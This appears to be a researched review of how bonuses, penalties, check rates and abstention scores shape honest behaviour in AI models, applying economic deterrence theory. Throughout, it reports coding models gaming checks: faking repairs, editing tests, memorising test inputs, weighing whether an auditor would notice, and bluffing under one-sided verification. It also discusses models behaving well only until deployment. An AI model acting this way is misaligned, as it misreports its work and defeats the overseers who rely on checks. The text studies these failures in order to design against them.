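# Bonuses and penalties in the oversight of machine learning systems: when payoff tables induce honest behaviour

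## Payoff tables and the basic condition for honesty

Overseeing a machine learning system means checking what it does and acting on the results. Checks take money and attention, so overseers usually examine only part of the system's work. They can still influence the rest by attaching a bonus to work that passes a check and a penalty to work that fails. If the amounts are suitable, a party with quite different goals from its overseers will find honest work the better choice, even on jobs that nobody checks. Economists developed much of this theory between the 1960s and the 1980s to study employees, contractors and criminals. Researchers now apply it to AI models and to the people and firms involved with them, such as annotators who label training data and companies that rent out computing power.

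Suppose a company uses a coding model to repair faults in its software, and credits the model for each repair the company accepts. Its engineers have time to test one repair in three. The model can find the fault and fix it, or it can write a few lines that return the right answer for the inputs in the bug report and leave the fault in place. On two jobs out of three, nobody will notice the difference, at least not soon.

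Coding models do produce work of this sort. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 programming jobs, the largest an entire operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of each separate feature, but not a further set that used the same features in combination. Every frontier agent passed nearly all the visible tests but did much worse on the hidden ones. At the 90th percentile of runs, the gap between the two pass rates grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size. One agent's "compiler" was a 2,900-line lookup table of memorized test inputs. Weaker models had larger gaps, so part of the gap is probably due to inability, which no payoff can fix. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) comes closer to showing a real choice, because it found that frontier coding models tended to obtain the answers to hard problems from somewhere instead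 of deriving them.

### One agent, one overseer, one table

The agent is the party under oversight, here the coding model. The overseer, here the engineers, checks the agent. The designer, here the company's management, sets the payoffs for the agent and the overseer. A payoff table lists what each party gets for every combination of choices.

In this example, a proper repair takes effort worth 5 to the agent. Faking the repair saves that 5 and frees time for the agent to earn another 5 on other work, so it gains 10 by cheating. An accepted repair earns a bonus of 25, and a repair that a check exposes as fake brings a penalty of 15. Each check lowers the overseer's payoff by 3, and an undetected fake does damage worth 12. For now, checks make no mistakes. The agent's payoff comes first in each cell.

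| | Overseer checks | Overseer does not check |
|---|---|---|
| Agent works honestly | 20, −3 | 20, 0 |
| Agent cheats | −10, −3 | 30, −12 |

A best reply is the choice that gives a party the most, given what the other party does. The agent's best reply is honesty if the overseer checks (20 against −10) and cheating if the overseer does not (30 against 20). A dominant strategy is a choice that is best whatever the other party does, and neither party has one in this table. If the company paid 25 for every repair regardless of the checks, cheating would be best for the agent in both columns and would therefore be its dominant strategy.

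An equilibrium is a set of choices from which neither party gains by changing its own choice alone. The table has only a mixed equilibrium, in which both parties choose at random with fixed probabilities. No single cell is an equilibrium, because an overseer facing an honest agent saves money by not checking, an unchecked agent does better by cheating, a cheating agent makes checks worthwhile, and a checked agent does better by being honest. In the mixed equilibrium, the overseer checks a quarter of the time, so honesty and cheating are each worth 20 to the agent. The agent cheats a quarter of the time, so checking and not checking each cost the overseer 3.

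So an overseer who decides case by case whether a check is worthwhile will face a good deal of cheating. An overseer who can commit to a rate of checking, and keep to it even when checks seem pointless, does better. If the overseer always checks at a rate of one in three, the agent gets about 16.7 on average from cheating and still gets 20 from honesty. The rest of the derivation assumes that the overseer commits to a fixed rate.

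### The condition

Real checks miss some dishonest work and wrongly fail some honest work. Let q be the detection rate, the probability that a piece of dishonest work is checked and found dishonest. Let a be the false alarm rate, the probability that a piece of honest work is checked and wrongly failed. Suppose the engineers test one repair in three and, among those they test, catch nine in ten fakes and wrongly fail 15 in 100 honest repairs. Then q = 0.3 and a = 0.05.

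Write B for the bonus, P for the penalty, g for the gain from cheating and c for the cost of honest work. The bonus goes to every repair that no check has faulted. On average the agent gets

honest work: (1 − a)B − aP − c

cheating: (1 − q)B − qP − c + g

Honesty pays when the upper line is at least as large as the lower one. The cost c cancels, and what remains is

**(q − a)(B + P) ≥ g**

An agent that fails a check loses the bonus and owes the penalty, so failing leaves it B + P worse off than passing. Cheating raises the chance of failing by q − a. With a gain from cheating of 10 and the error rates above, B + P must be at least 10 / 0.25 = 40.

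The bonus and the penalty affect whether honesty has the higher payoff only through their sum. A bonus of 40 with no penalty therefore gives the agent the same reason to be honest as a penalty of 40 with no bonus. The choice between them still matters a great deal for other reasons.

The quality of the check matters at least as much as the size of the stakes. If the false alarm rate rises from 0.05 to 0.2, the necessary sum rises from 40 to 100, and at a rate of 0.29 it reaches 1,000. When honest and dishonest work fail equally often (q = a), the verdict carries no information about what the agent did, so no payoff can help. If honest work fails more often than dishonest work, raising the stakes makes cheating more attractive.

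Software testers can easily create that last case. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) wrote 20 small programming tasks in which one of the five tests contradicted the written specification. They told each model to follow the specification, and also that the task would count as accepted when all tests passed. An honest solution therefore always failed, while a rigged one could pass. GPT-5.6 Sol rigged its solution in 86% of episodes, and Qwen3.7-Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated in 69% and 65%, sometimes by editing the tests. Two Claude models never cheated in 240 episodes, so the stated acceptance rule alone does not determine behaviour.

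The experimenters later added a sentence saying that the specification took priority and that honestly reporting the conflict was an acceptable outcome. Cheating then disappeared in all 280 episodes, across seven models, without a larger bonus or the threat of a penalty. The added sentence both clarified an ambiguous instruction and stopped honest work from counting as failure, so it is unclear how much each change contributed.

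### Why most designs use both

If only the sum matters, the simplest design would be a penalty of 40 and nothing else. Two things stand in the way.

The agent has to be willing to take part. An honest agent expects to receive (1 − a)B − aP, and it will turn the work down unless that covers its cost:

(1 − a)B − aP ≥ c

With a penalty alone, the left side is negative because an honest agent would lose 2 on average. The penalty also cannot exceed what the agent has to lose. If that limit is 15, B must be at least 25 for the bonus and penalty to sum to 40.

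At B = 25 and P = 15, an honest agent receives 0.95 × 25 − 0.05 × 15 = 23 on average. Subtracting 5 for its work leaves a surplus of 18. The next table shows how this surplus depends on the split between B and P when their sum is fixed at 40.

| Penalty P | Bonus B | Honest agent's expected pay | Surplus after the cost of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 38 | 33 |
| 15 | 25 | 23 | 18 |
| 33 | 7 | 5 | 0 |

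The incentive to be honest is the same in every row, but the cost to the designer differs. Each extra unit of penalty that the agent can bear saves the designer one unit of pay, up to a penalty of 33, where the agent is only just willing to work.

The surplus also depends on what the company pays for unchecked work. If it paid the bonus only for repairs that its engineers had tested and passed, the condition for honesty would not change, because an unchecked repair would earn nothing whether it was real or fake. The honest agent's expected pay would drop from 23 to about 6.3, leaving a surplus of 1.3. The company would pay much less, but the agent would go unpaid for two jobs in three and might want compensation for the uncertainty.

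*Further Topics in Moral Hazard* (Rasmusen, 2005) works through the same problem with an executive in place of a model. High effort costs the executive 10. The firm's profit is either 400 or zero, and the probability of zero is 0.1 under high effort and 0.5 under low effort. Profit serves as the check, so the detection rate is 0.5 and the false alarm rate is 0.1. By the condition, pay when profit is 400 must exceed pay when profit is zero by at least 10 / (0.5 − 0.1) = 25, which matches Rasmusen's figure.

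An executive who could get 5 elsewhere needs an expected wage of 15 to cover effort and the other job. Pay of 17.5 after a good year and −7.5 after a bad one would meet both requirements exactly. But this executive has no money to pay a penalty, so pay cannot go below zero, and the firm has to offer 25 and 0. The executive then expects 12.5 after the cost of effort, more than double the 5 available elsewhere. The firm accepts this because it earns 337.5 if it pays enough to make the executive work hard, and 195 if it pays less and the executive is idle.

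Economists call pay of this kind an efficiency wage, and the surplus in it can also discourage dishonesty. An agent that expects 18 from each future job loses all those payments if the company stops using it, which is a larger penalty than any single fine. Rasmusen notes that this effect usually depends on a repeated relationship. Designers can also raise the limit on penalties by having the agent put money down in advance. Contractors on the San Francisco BART railway, for example, had to post a performance bond of 100 percent. Poor agents cannot do this, so the bonus has to provide the incentive instead.

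### Becker's case for rare checks and large penalties

The classic economic account of deterrence leaves bonuses out altogether. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that people commit an offence when its expected utility exceeds what they could get from using their time and resources in other ways. Let Y be the income from the offence, f the punishment in money terms, p the probability of conviction and U the offender's utility. The offence is then worth

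pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y)

and it loses value as either p or f goes up. Becker's offenders have no special criminal character. Their benefits and costs differ from other people's, and that is all.

Becker looked for the combination of the probability of conviction, p, and the severity of punishment, f, that minimised the sum of the net harm from offences, the cost of catching and convicting offenders, and the cost of the punishments. Fines cost society almost nothing because the money only changes hands, whereas society must pay for prison guards and buildings.

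The best-known result is that if offenders are risk neutral, meaning that they care only about averages, the cheapest policy combines a probability of conviction close to zero with an enormous punishment. The number of offences then depends only on the product pf, so halving the probability of conviction and doubling the punishment leaves it unchanged and saves money on police and courts. The same step can be repeated indefinitely. For the coding model, with no bonus and no false alarms, the condition reduces to qP ≥ 10. A penalty of about 33 is enough when checks catch three fakes in ten, and a penalty of 10,000 is enough when they catch one in a thousand, at which point almost none of the engineers would be needed for checking.

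The limit on penalties is the most serious problem for this argument. If the agent can lose at most 15 and there is no bonus, q has to be at least two thirds, so the engineers must check most of the work. A bonus can make up for the limited penalty, but then checking rarely becomes expensive. Suppose the engineers test one repair in thirty, so that q = 0.03 and a = 0.005. The bonus and penalty must then add up to 400, which requires a bonus of 385, and the company pays that bonus on almost every job to save on testing.

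If every false alarm comes from a check, checking less often also produces fewer false alarms, which offsets the larger penalty needed when checks are rarer. With a penalty alone, an honest agent loses 0.05 × 40 = 2 on average when the engineers test one repair in three, and 0.0005 × 4,000 = 2 when they test one in three hundred. If some accusations have another source, such as mistaken customer complaints, they keep arriving at the same rate however few checks there are. Once q falls to that background rate, no penalty works.

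Risk aversion (a dislike of uncertain outcomes) strengthens the case for deterring guilty parties with rare checks and large penalties. Becker showed that a risk-averse offender responds more to a rise in the punishment than to an equal percentage rise in its probability. The common objection that risk aversion counts against such penalties holds only for honest agents. An honest agent that dislikes risk will not accept a 1 in 2,000 chance of losing 4,000 for the same wage as a 1 in 20 chance of losing 40, so the designer has to pay it extra to take part.

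Becker himself had doubts about extreme punishments. Judges and juries may refuse to convict when the sentence is very severe, so the chance of conviction can fall as the penalty rises. An engineer who knows that a failed check will ruin a supplier may likewise hesitate to record a failure. Becker also cited estimates for seven American felonies in which the probability of conviction usually had more effect on offending than the severity of the sentence. In his model, this pattern implies that offenders like risk, in which case the best policy generally keeps the chance of conviction well above zero.

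### Payment and training reward

The analysis so far applies whatever the payoffs consist of. For a person or a firm, they are money or something with a price. For an AI model, the designer can provide payoffs in either of two ways, and the theory applies differently to each.

A designer can promise a model a payoff, much like offering payment, usually by describing it in the prompt and leaving the model to take it into account. The evidence that current models respond to such promises is patchy. Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Effort*, gave 23 models eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers or counting the zeros in a grid. Offering money for correct answers had no detectable effect. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*, found the same for tips and threats on difficult academic questions.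 Both results concern accuracy, which a tip can't improve if the model is already doing its best. They don't show whether a promised payoff would lead a model to pass up a chance to cheat.

Ozer and Nti came closer to that question. In half of their episodes, they told the model that a human auditor would review every change it made to a file, which implies a higher detection rate, but they named no penalty. Across the five models in the planned study, the odds of cheating were about 40% lower with this notice, but the difference was not statistically significant after they corrected for multiple tests. The effect varied by model. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 97% of episodes without the notice and 75% with it. Kimi K3, which they added afterwards, cheated in 57 of 60 episodes without the notice and 26 of 60 with it. The cheating rates of DeepSeek, Qwen and Gemini barely changed. A designer who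 relies on announced checks would need to measure how the particular model responds to them.

It is also easy to misjudge what counts as a penalty. Models can represent deterrence. In *Law in Silico* (2025), simulated citizens offended less as the punishment in their instructions grew more severe, and not at all once serious consequences were likely. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) simulated a town of AI agents and recorded 267 and 260 crimes over five runs under two sets of rules meant to deter crime, compared with 191 without them. One agent, Anchor, committed about 90% of all the crimes in the study. Its instructions were to stir up "productive conflict", and it reasoned that a report to the police was more conflict, so the penalty was, if anything, a bonus. Among the other agents, crimes fell from 39 to 18 under one set of rules and to 9 under the other. Even so, this was a weak test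 of deterrence, because victims had to walk to the police station to report a crime and seldom did.

The alternative to a promise is a training reward. In reinforcement learning, a program scores each attempt, and the training algorithm uses the score to change the model's weights, the numbers inside it that determine how it responds. The model need not know that any of this happens. The simplest algorithms of this type, policy gradient methods, make an action more likely if it scored above average and less likely if it scored below. Consider a model that cheats with probability x. In the simplest case, the average push that training gives to the log-odds of cheating is proportional to

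x(1 − x)[g − (q − a)(B + P)]

where g is now whatever extra reward cheating collects apart from the verdict, for instance under a rule that favours short answers. The bracket is the basic condition again. Training drives cheating down in exactly the cases where an agent that reasoned about its payoffs would prefer honesty. The irrelevance of the split carries over too, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the average push unchanged.

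Effort costs do not carry over unless the score includes them, but failed tests create a different problem. An honest attempt at a hard task often fails, and the failure lowers its reward just as a false alarm would. If honest repairs pass 20% of the time and fakes pass 70%, then the failure rate of honest work (0.8) replaces a, the failure rate of fakes (0.3) replaces q, and every increase in B + P trains the model more strongly to cheat. This may partly explain why *Coding or Cheating?* found the behaviour on hard problems in particular.

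The participation condition no longer applies, because a model in training cannot refuse the work. Nor does the limit on penalties, because the designer can make a score as negative as they like. Becker's argument for rare checks still fails here, because a training algorithm learns only from scores it actually assigns, whereas a person can fear a punishment that nobody has ever suffered. If a model cheats in one episode out of a hundred and checks catch one fake in a thousand, the large penalty is applied about once in 100,000 episodes. Until then, the model receives the bonus for every fake that passes, which makes the next fake more likely.

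The factor x(1 − x) matters for a similar reason. It is zero when the model never cheats or always cheats, so training cannot reinforce a behaviour that never occurs. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* suggests that many current models finish training without certain forms of cheating that would have earned more reward, because the models never happened to try them. An equilibrium in training is therefore weaker than one between reasoning parties, since it means only that nothing the model still tries would score higher.

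What training rewards can also differ from what the model ends up wanting, if "wanting" is the right word. Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it and need not create any desire for reward. A robot that earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin may come to seek out rubbish rather than the button that delivers the reward. In a note added in 2023, Turner limits the essay to policy gradient methods that work without a model of the environment. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* lists several motives that would all score equally well: a drive for reward itself, a long-term aim that the model serves by behaving well until deployment, or a collection of narrower habits. A payoff table can predict which behaviour wins in training without showing which of these motives produces it, and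 the motives may lead to different behaviour once the checks stop.

Some signs suggest that models are moving towards the first of these motives. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes misbehaviour in current models as still incoherent but increasingly like an effort to do well in training and evaluations. In 163 of the 467 cheating episodes that Ozer and Nti examined, the model's reasoning considered whether a grader or auditor would notice. A model with that motive would treat a training reward much as a contractor treats a fee. It would respond to announced checks and to finding out that there are none.

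## Scoring answers so that admitting ignorance pays

A language model that does not know the answer to a question can say so or guess. Because a fluent guess looks the same as knowledge, a grader with an answer key can tell whether the answer is right, but not whether the model knew it. To discourage guessing, the designer has to make abstention, such as replying "I don't know", worth more than an answer the model is unsure of.

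### The threshold for answering

Let a correct answer earn 1, a wrong answer −L and an abstention s. If the model's answer has probability p of being correct, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p)L = (1 + L)p − L

while abstaining earns s for certain. Answering pays when

**p > (s + L)/(1 + L)**

The right-hand side is the abstention threshold. With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer and a credit of 0.4 for abstaining, the threshold is 1.4/2 = 0.7. A model that is 60% sure averages 0.2 by answering and gets 0.4 by abstaining. If it is 80% sure, it averages 0.6 by answering, which is better than abstaining.

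As with the basic condition for honesty, only the differences between payoffs matter. Compared with abstaining, a correct answer gains 1 − s and a wrong one loses s + L. The designer can raise the threshold by increasing either the penalty or the credit for abstaining, but if the credit is 1 or more, answering never scores better than abstaining.

Most tests of language models grade on accuracy alone, with no penalty for errors and no credit for abstaining, so a guess is worthwhile whenever it has any chance of being right. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argued that this is one reason models keep stating falsehoods with confidence. Their journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), proves that abstaining is never the best response under right-or-wrong grading, whatever the model believes about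 the answer.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* shows how scoring by accuracy alone distorts rankings. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, o4-mini answered 24% correctly, got 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. The older model ranks higher on accuracy, but a penalty of only 0.05 points per error would reverse the order.

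Developers use benchmark scores to choose data, algorithms and models, so a bad scoring rule can shape what they build even though benchmarks do not train models directly. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that only one, WildBench, gave even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" attributes false answers only partly to payoffs. A model first learns to predict text, and some facts appear too rarely in the training data for it to learn them. If a fifth of the birthdays in that data appear exactly once, the paper's theory predicts that the model will get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong at this stage. A better scoring rule can't teach the model those birthdays, but it can make "I don't know" score higher than a guess.

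### Stating the rule in the question

The right threshold depends on the use. Inventing the meaning of an acronym usually does little harm, whereas inventing the weight limit of a lift could kill someone. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose that evaluators state the scoring rule in the question itself, and do so in the main benchmarks instead of adding more specialised hallucination tests. They call such questions "open rubric".

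For a chosen threshold t, the evaluator can write the rule in either of two forms. The first scores an abstention 0 and an error −t/(1 − t), and the second scores an abstention t and an error 0.

| Threshold t | Penalty form: correct, abstain, wrong | Credit form: correct, abstain, wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1, 0, −1 | 1, 0.5, 0 |
| 0.75 | 1, 0, −3 | 1, 0.75, 0 |
| 0.9 | 1, 0, −9 | 1, 0.9, 0 |

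Both forms imply the same threshold, t. In the penalty form, s = 0, so the threshold is L/(1 + L), which equals t when L = t/(1 − t). In the credit form, L = 0 and s = t, so the threshold is t. Subtracting t from every payoff in the credit form and dividing by 1 − t produces the penalty form, and neither step changes which choice is best.

To test whether the change would affect developers' choices, Kalai and colleagues tried a safeguard on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. Each model answered twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. The safeguard lowered every model's score under ordinary accuracy grading, with GPT-5 dropping from 0.49 to 0.42. When the question stated a threshold of 0.5, equivalent to a penalty of 1, the safeguard raised every score, and GPT-5 went from 0.18 to 0.30. A developer choosing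 by score would therefore adopt the safeguard only under the second rule.

### Scoring stated probabilities

A designer can also ask the model how sure it is and score the number. A scoring rule is proper if a model gets its best average score by stating the probability it actually believes. The best-known example is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability r and the outcome y, where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the true probability is p, the average squared gap is

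(r − p)² + p(1 − p)

which is smallest when r = p. Overstating and understating confidence both make it larger.

This is the abstention rule applied at every threshold at once. Suppose the model states r, and the designer then draws a threshold t at random between 0 and 1. If r is above t, the answer counts, earning 1 − t if correct and −t if wrong. Otherwise it counts as an abstention and earns nothing. Averaged over all thresholds, the score is ry − r²/2, and doubling it gives

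y − (r − y)²

or one point for a correct answer, minus the Brier score. A model that is 70% sure averages 0.49 by saying so and only 0.40 by claiming certainty. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, point out that an existing training method called RLCR uses exactly this reward. Each user can then apply a threshold of their own to the stated probability, though the RLCR model they examined only ever gave its confidence to one decimal place.

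### Whether models follow a stated rule

The four frontier models in the SimpleQA experiment abstained more as the threshold rose, and they scored better when told about the penalty. With a penalty of 1, Grok 4 scored 0.02 when the question did not mention the penalty and 0.22 when it did. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored worse than the zero they would have got by abstaining every time. Fewer than 75% of the answers they gave were correct at a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9.

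Smaller open models did much worse. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 checkpoints, or saved versions, of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The prompt stated the credit for abstaining. In some runs it also included the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." At a threshold of 0.75, this line raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it.

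An evaluator who saw only the 91% abstention rate would have called these models cautious. That rate had little room to rise, but this doesn't fully explain the flat response, because four other models that abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions moved by at most 3.4 points. Moon also looked for questions that a model declined at a low threshold and answered at a higher one, which makes no sense if its beliefs stay the same. In one checkpoint, 40% of questions showed such reversals when the extra line was absent.

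In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 mini questions that included many obscure facts, told it the payoffs for each outcome, and asked it to state its confidence. They found that credit for abstaining had much more effect than penalties for errors.

| Correct, wrong, abstain | Threshold implied by the payoffs | Share of given answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, 0.4 | 0.7 | 41.8% |
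| 1, −100, 0.4 | 0.994 | 42.5% |
| 1, −1, 40 | none: always abstain | 28.5% |

A hundredfold penalty had almost no effect on GPT-5 mini, although it should have stopped the model from answering unless it was almost certain. A hundredfold credit for abstaining did make the model more careful, but it still gave about two thirds of the answers it would have got right, whereas an agent following the payoffs would have abstained on every question. The model seems to have treated the credit as a hint that abstaining was welcome, without comparing it with the other payoffs. To reconcile the two studies, Moon similarly suggests that whether abstaining earns any credit may matter more than how much it earns.

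Instructions without payoffs also had a large effect. Zong and colleagues added five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. GPT-5 mini then answered 56% of the questions instead of 68%, and the error rate among its answers fell from 42% to 36%. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 3 8B, the principles improved the choice of which questions to answer more than the abstention credit did.

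Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, left out payoffs and instructed models to abstain below a given level of confidence. The models took the instructed level into account, but imprecisely. Moon notes that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of four-option multiple-choice questions at a threshold of 10%. It should have answered all of them, since even a blind guess has a 25% chance of being right. The same prompt barely worked on Gemma 3 27B, which abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. The experimenters had to try 20 paraphrases to find a wording that produced reliable abstention.

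### Training with abstention scores

Because stated payoffs have uneven effects, several groups have built them into the training reward instead. The experiments below use questions whose answers a program can mark right or wrong, so they do not cover the bluffing that can arise when a grader can verify only part of the work.

The simplest approach is a fixed penalty. TruthRL, as He and colleagues describe it, gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error, which sets the threshold for answering at 0.5. The reward doesn't depend on the accuracy the user asks for, so the model has no reason to adjust to it. In their comparison, a model trained this way abstained at nearly the same rate whatever the accuracy target in the prompt. A designer who wants a different threshold has to train another model.

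Training one model for many thresholds is difficult. An earlier method, Explicit Risk Thresholding, put a randomly chosen target in each prompt and set the penalty to match, but the resulting model ignored the target. He et al. trace the failure to the training algorithm, GRPO, which samples a group of attempts at each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

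That division can erase the effect of a larger penalty. Suppose four of eight attempts are wrong and the other four are abstentions. A wrong answer earns −1 at a threshold of 0.5 and −9 at 0.9, while an abstention earns 0 at both. After the division, wrong answers get −1 and abstentions get +1 in both cases, so the model gets the same training signal. Only a group containing correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions preserves the difference, and such groups were rare.

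He and colleagues removed the division, but large penalties at high targets then dominated the training and made it unstable. They solved this by gradually scaling down the rewards at high targets during training. This doesn't change the threshold, because all three payoffs are multiplied by the same positive number. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, their 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy among the answers given rose from about 68% to 81%. Both changes are in the right direction, although 81% is still short of the requested 90%.

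The schedule seems to matter. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) also left out the division, training Qwen3-14B with rewards of 1 − t, −t and 0 throughout. Raising the requested threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 reduced the share of questions answered by about 2 percentage points, both in this model and in a control whose training penalty ignored the request. When He and colleagues used this scaled-down form of the rewards from the start, their model did not learn to distinguish targets either. The much smaller training set, 504 questions against 30,000, may also have contributed.

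Moon instead trained a model on examples of when to answer and when to abstain at two thresholds, 0.5 and 0.9. At 0.3, a threshold it was not trained on, the model should have answered more questions than at 0.5, but it answered fewer. At 0.75 it answered 1% of questions, but adding "Keep your reply to a few words" raised this to more than 93%. A version trained on four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, but the same sentence also undid its tendency to abstain.

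#### Collapse into constant abstention

Slightly too much credit for abstaining can teach a model to stop answering altogether. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. A correct answer scored 1, an error scored −1, and only the score for abstaining, s, varied. To maximise its expected score, a model should answer only when its probability of being correct exceeds (1 + s)/2.

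| Payoff for abstaining | Implied threshold | Granite 2B abstains | Qwen 4B abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 100% | 41% |

Before training, Granite got 46.8% of the questions right when it had to answer, and Qwen got 67.5%. A model that could not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones would score best by answering everything when its overall accuracy exceeded the threshold, and nothing otherwise. This crude rule predicts Granite's jump between thresholds of 0.375 and 0.5. Qwen, whose accuracy stayed above the highest threshold, kept answering more than half the questions.

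Granite's choice of which questions to answer partly reflected its ability. When abstaining earned nothing, it answered 15% of questions correctly and 6% wrongly, so it was far more accurate than usual on the questions it answered. If it had kept to this pattern when the credit for abstaining rose to 0.3, it would have averaged a reward of about 0.32. It stopped answering instead, which made it useless but still earned 0.30. That difference is too small to rely on with a test set of only about 100 questions.

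Lowering the credit afterwards would not undo the collapse, because training cannot reinforce answers that Granite no longer gives. On open-ended mathematics questions, Granite had the opposite problem. It said "I don't know" to only 0.03% of them at the start, and to none after training with a payoff of −0.25 for abstaining. To deal with this, Jha and colleagues first trained the model on examples in which they had replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know". After further training with rewards, its errors on these questions fell from 54% to 26%, while its correct answers fell from 46% to 35%.

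A designer can reduce the risk of collapse by measuring the model's accuracy before choosing the credit, and by starting with a threshold below that accuracy.

### Finding the cause of a failure

The remedy for a model that guesses or abstains too much depends on whether the payoffs are wrong, the model does not respond to them, or its estimates of its chance of being right are inaccurate.

A designer can find a bad payoff table by calculating the threshold it implies. Plain accuracy implies a threshold of zero, and a credit of 0.3 put the threshold well above Granite's average accuracy. In both cases the model does roughly what the payoffs reward, so the designer should change the payoffs.

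It is harder to tell whether a model ignores its payoffs or misjudges its own knowledge, because both produce wrong answers where it should have abstained. A model that estimated its confidence accurately would score just as badly as an overconfident one if it disregarded the penalty, so the frontier models' negative scores, which Kalai and colleagues call a sign of overconfidence, could have either cause.

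Moon tried to separate the two by giving models the probability. The prompt showed a model its own answer, stated the chance that it was correct, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain under the rule. With a stated chance of 70%, for example, the model should answer at a threshold of 0.5 and abstain at 0.9. The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means switching between answering and abstaining exactly as the rule requires. They scored 0.18 when the prompt contained only numbers and no question. So the models mostly failed to apply the rule even when they did not need to estimate anything. However, some of them gave their own opinion of the answer about as much weight as the stated probability, which makes the result harder to interpret.

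Qwen3-14B reached 0.46 on the same test, but when it had to judge its own answers, it hardly changed how often it abstained. A model that can apply a threshold to a given number will not necessarily do so in practice.

There is good evidence that models have some internal signal of their own confidence, and that it affects whether they answer. Kumaran and colleagues altered the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B to raise or lower its confidence. Its abstention rate was 66.5% when they pushed confidence down the hardest and 7% when they pushed it up the hardest. When they urged GPT-4o to be careful without naming a confidence threshold, it behaved as if it had one of about 77%.

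If a model has useful confidence but does not apply the rule, the designer can apply it from outside. Moon asked each model whether its answer was true, converted its response into a probability using questions with known answers, and released the answer only if that probability exceeded the threshold. Thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 released 46%, 17% and 4% of answers. Terven and colleagues trained a separate copy of the model to judge answers. Compared with a filter based on the original model's confidence, this judge raised the share of questions answered on one dataset from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the error rate among those answers from 23.0% to 14.5%.

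An outside threshold still depends on accurate confidence estimates, and these often do not stay accurate on new questions. Moon used general trivia to convert confidence into probabilities, then applied the result to questions that included many obscure facts. At a threshold of 0.75, the filter did worse than abstaining on every question. The separate judge also scored below that baseline on a second dataset.

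Training the threshold into the model does not avoid this problem. The Qwen model that He and colleagues trained to follow accuracy targets could correctly answer only about 5% of the questions in SimpleQA-Verified, a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA. Its accuracy on the questions it chose to answer was 38 percentage points below the target, averaged across targets, and it would have scored higher by never answering.

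## Training a model when only one verdict can be checked

Scoring rules for abstention need an answer key, but for many tasks a designer can check only one of the two possible verdicts. A model that reviews a program and calls it buggy can supply a counterexample, an input on which the program fails, and a computer can confirm it by running the program. A verdict that the program is correct can't be confirmed this way, because the program may pass every available test and still fail on an input that nobody tried.

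Such failures are common. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, examined programs that two small Qwen models wrote for three sets of programming problems. Every program that failed the public tests was wrong, but so were 20% to 67% of those that passed, depending on the problem set and the model.

If these errors were random, they might only slow training down. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) modelled training with an unreliable checker and found that accuracy rises as long as the checker passes right answers more often than wrong ones, and falls if it does the reverse. This is the requirement that q exceed a in the basic condition for honesty, and their experiments with artificial noise matched the model. But a checker that misses a bug lets the same kind of mistake through every time, so a model can learn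 to make it. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) compared a checker that accepted numbers slightly above or below the true answer with one that accepted them on one side only. The one-sided checker made fewer errors at the start, but training with it went worse.

### When a bluff pays more than an attempt

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, worked out when a reward with this gap in it teaches a model to bluff. Suppose the reward pays b whenever the model calls a program correct, r for a counterexample that works, and nothing for one that does not. On a buggy program, "correct" is a bluff and always earns b. Offering a counterexample is an honest attempt. If attempts succeed with probability p, they earn pr on average, so attempting pays better when

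**pr/b > 1**

One of their code models succeeded in 73.5% of its attempts. With b at 0.3, r had to exceed 0.41.

Like the abstention threshold, this compares a certain payoff with a gamble, but here the dishonest answer earns the certain payoff. A bluff is never detected, so no penalty can deter it, and the designer can adjust only the two bonuses. Setting b to zero would remove the incentive to bluff, but also any incentive to call a working program correct.

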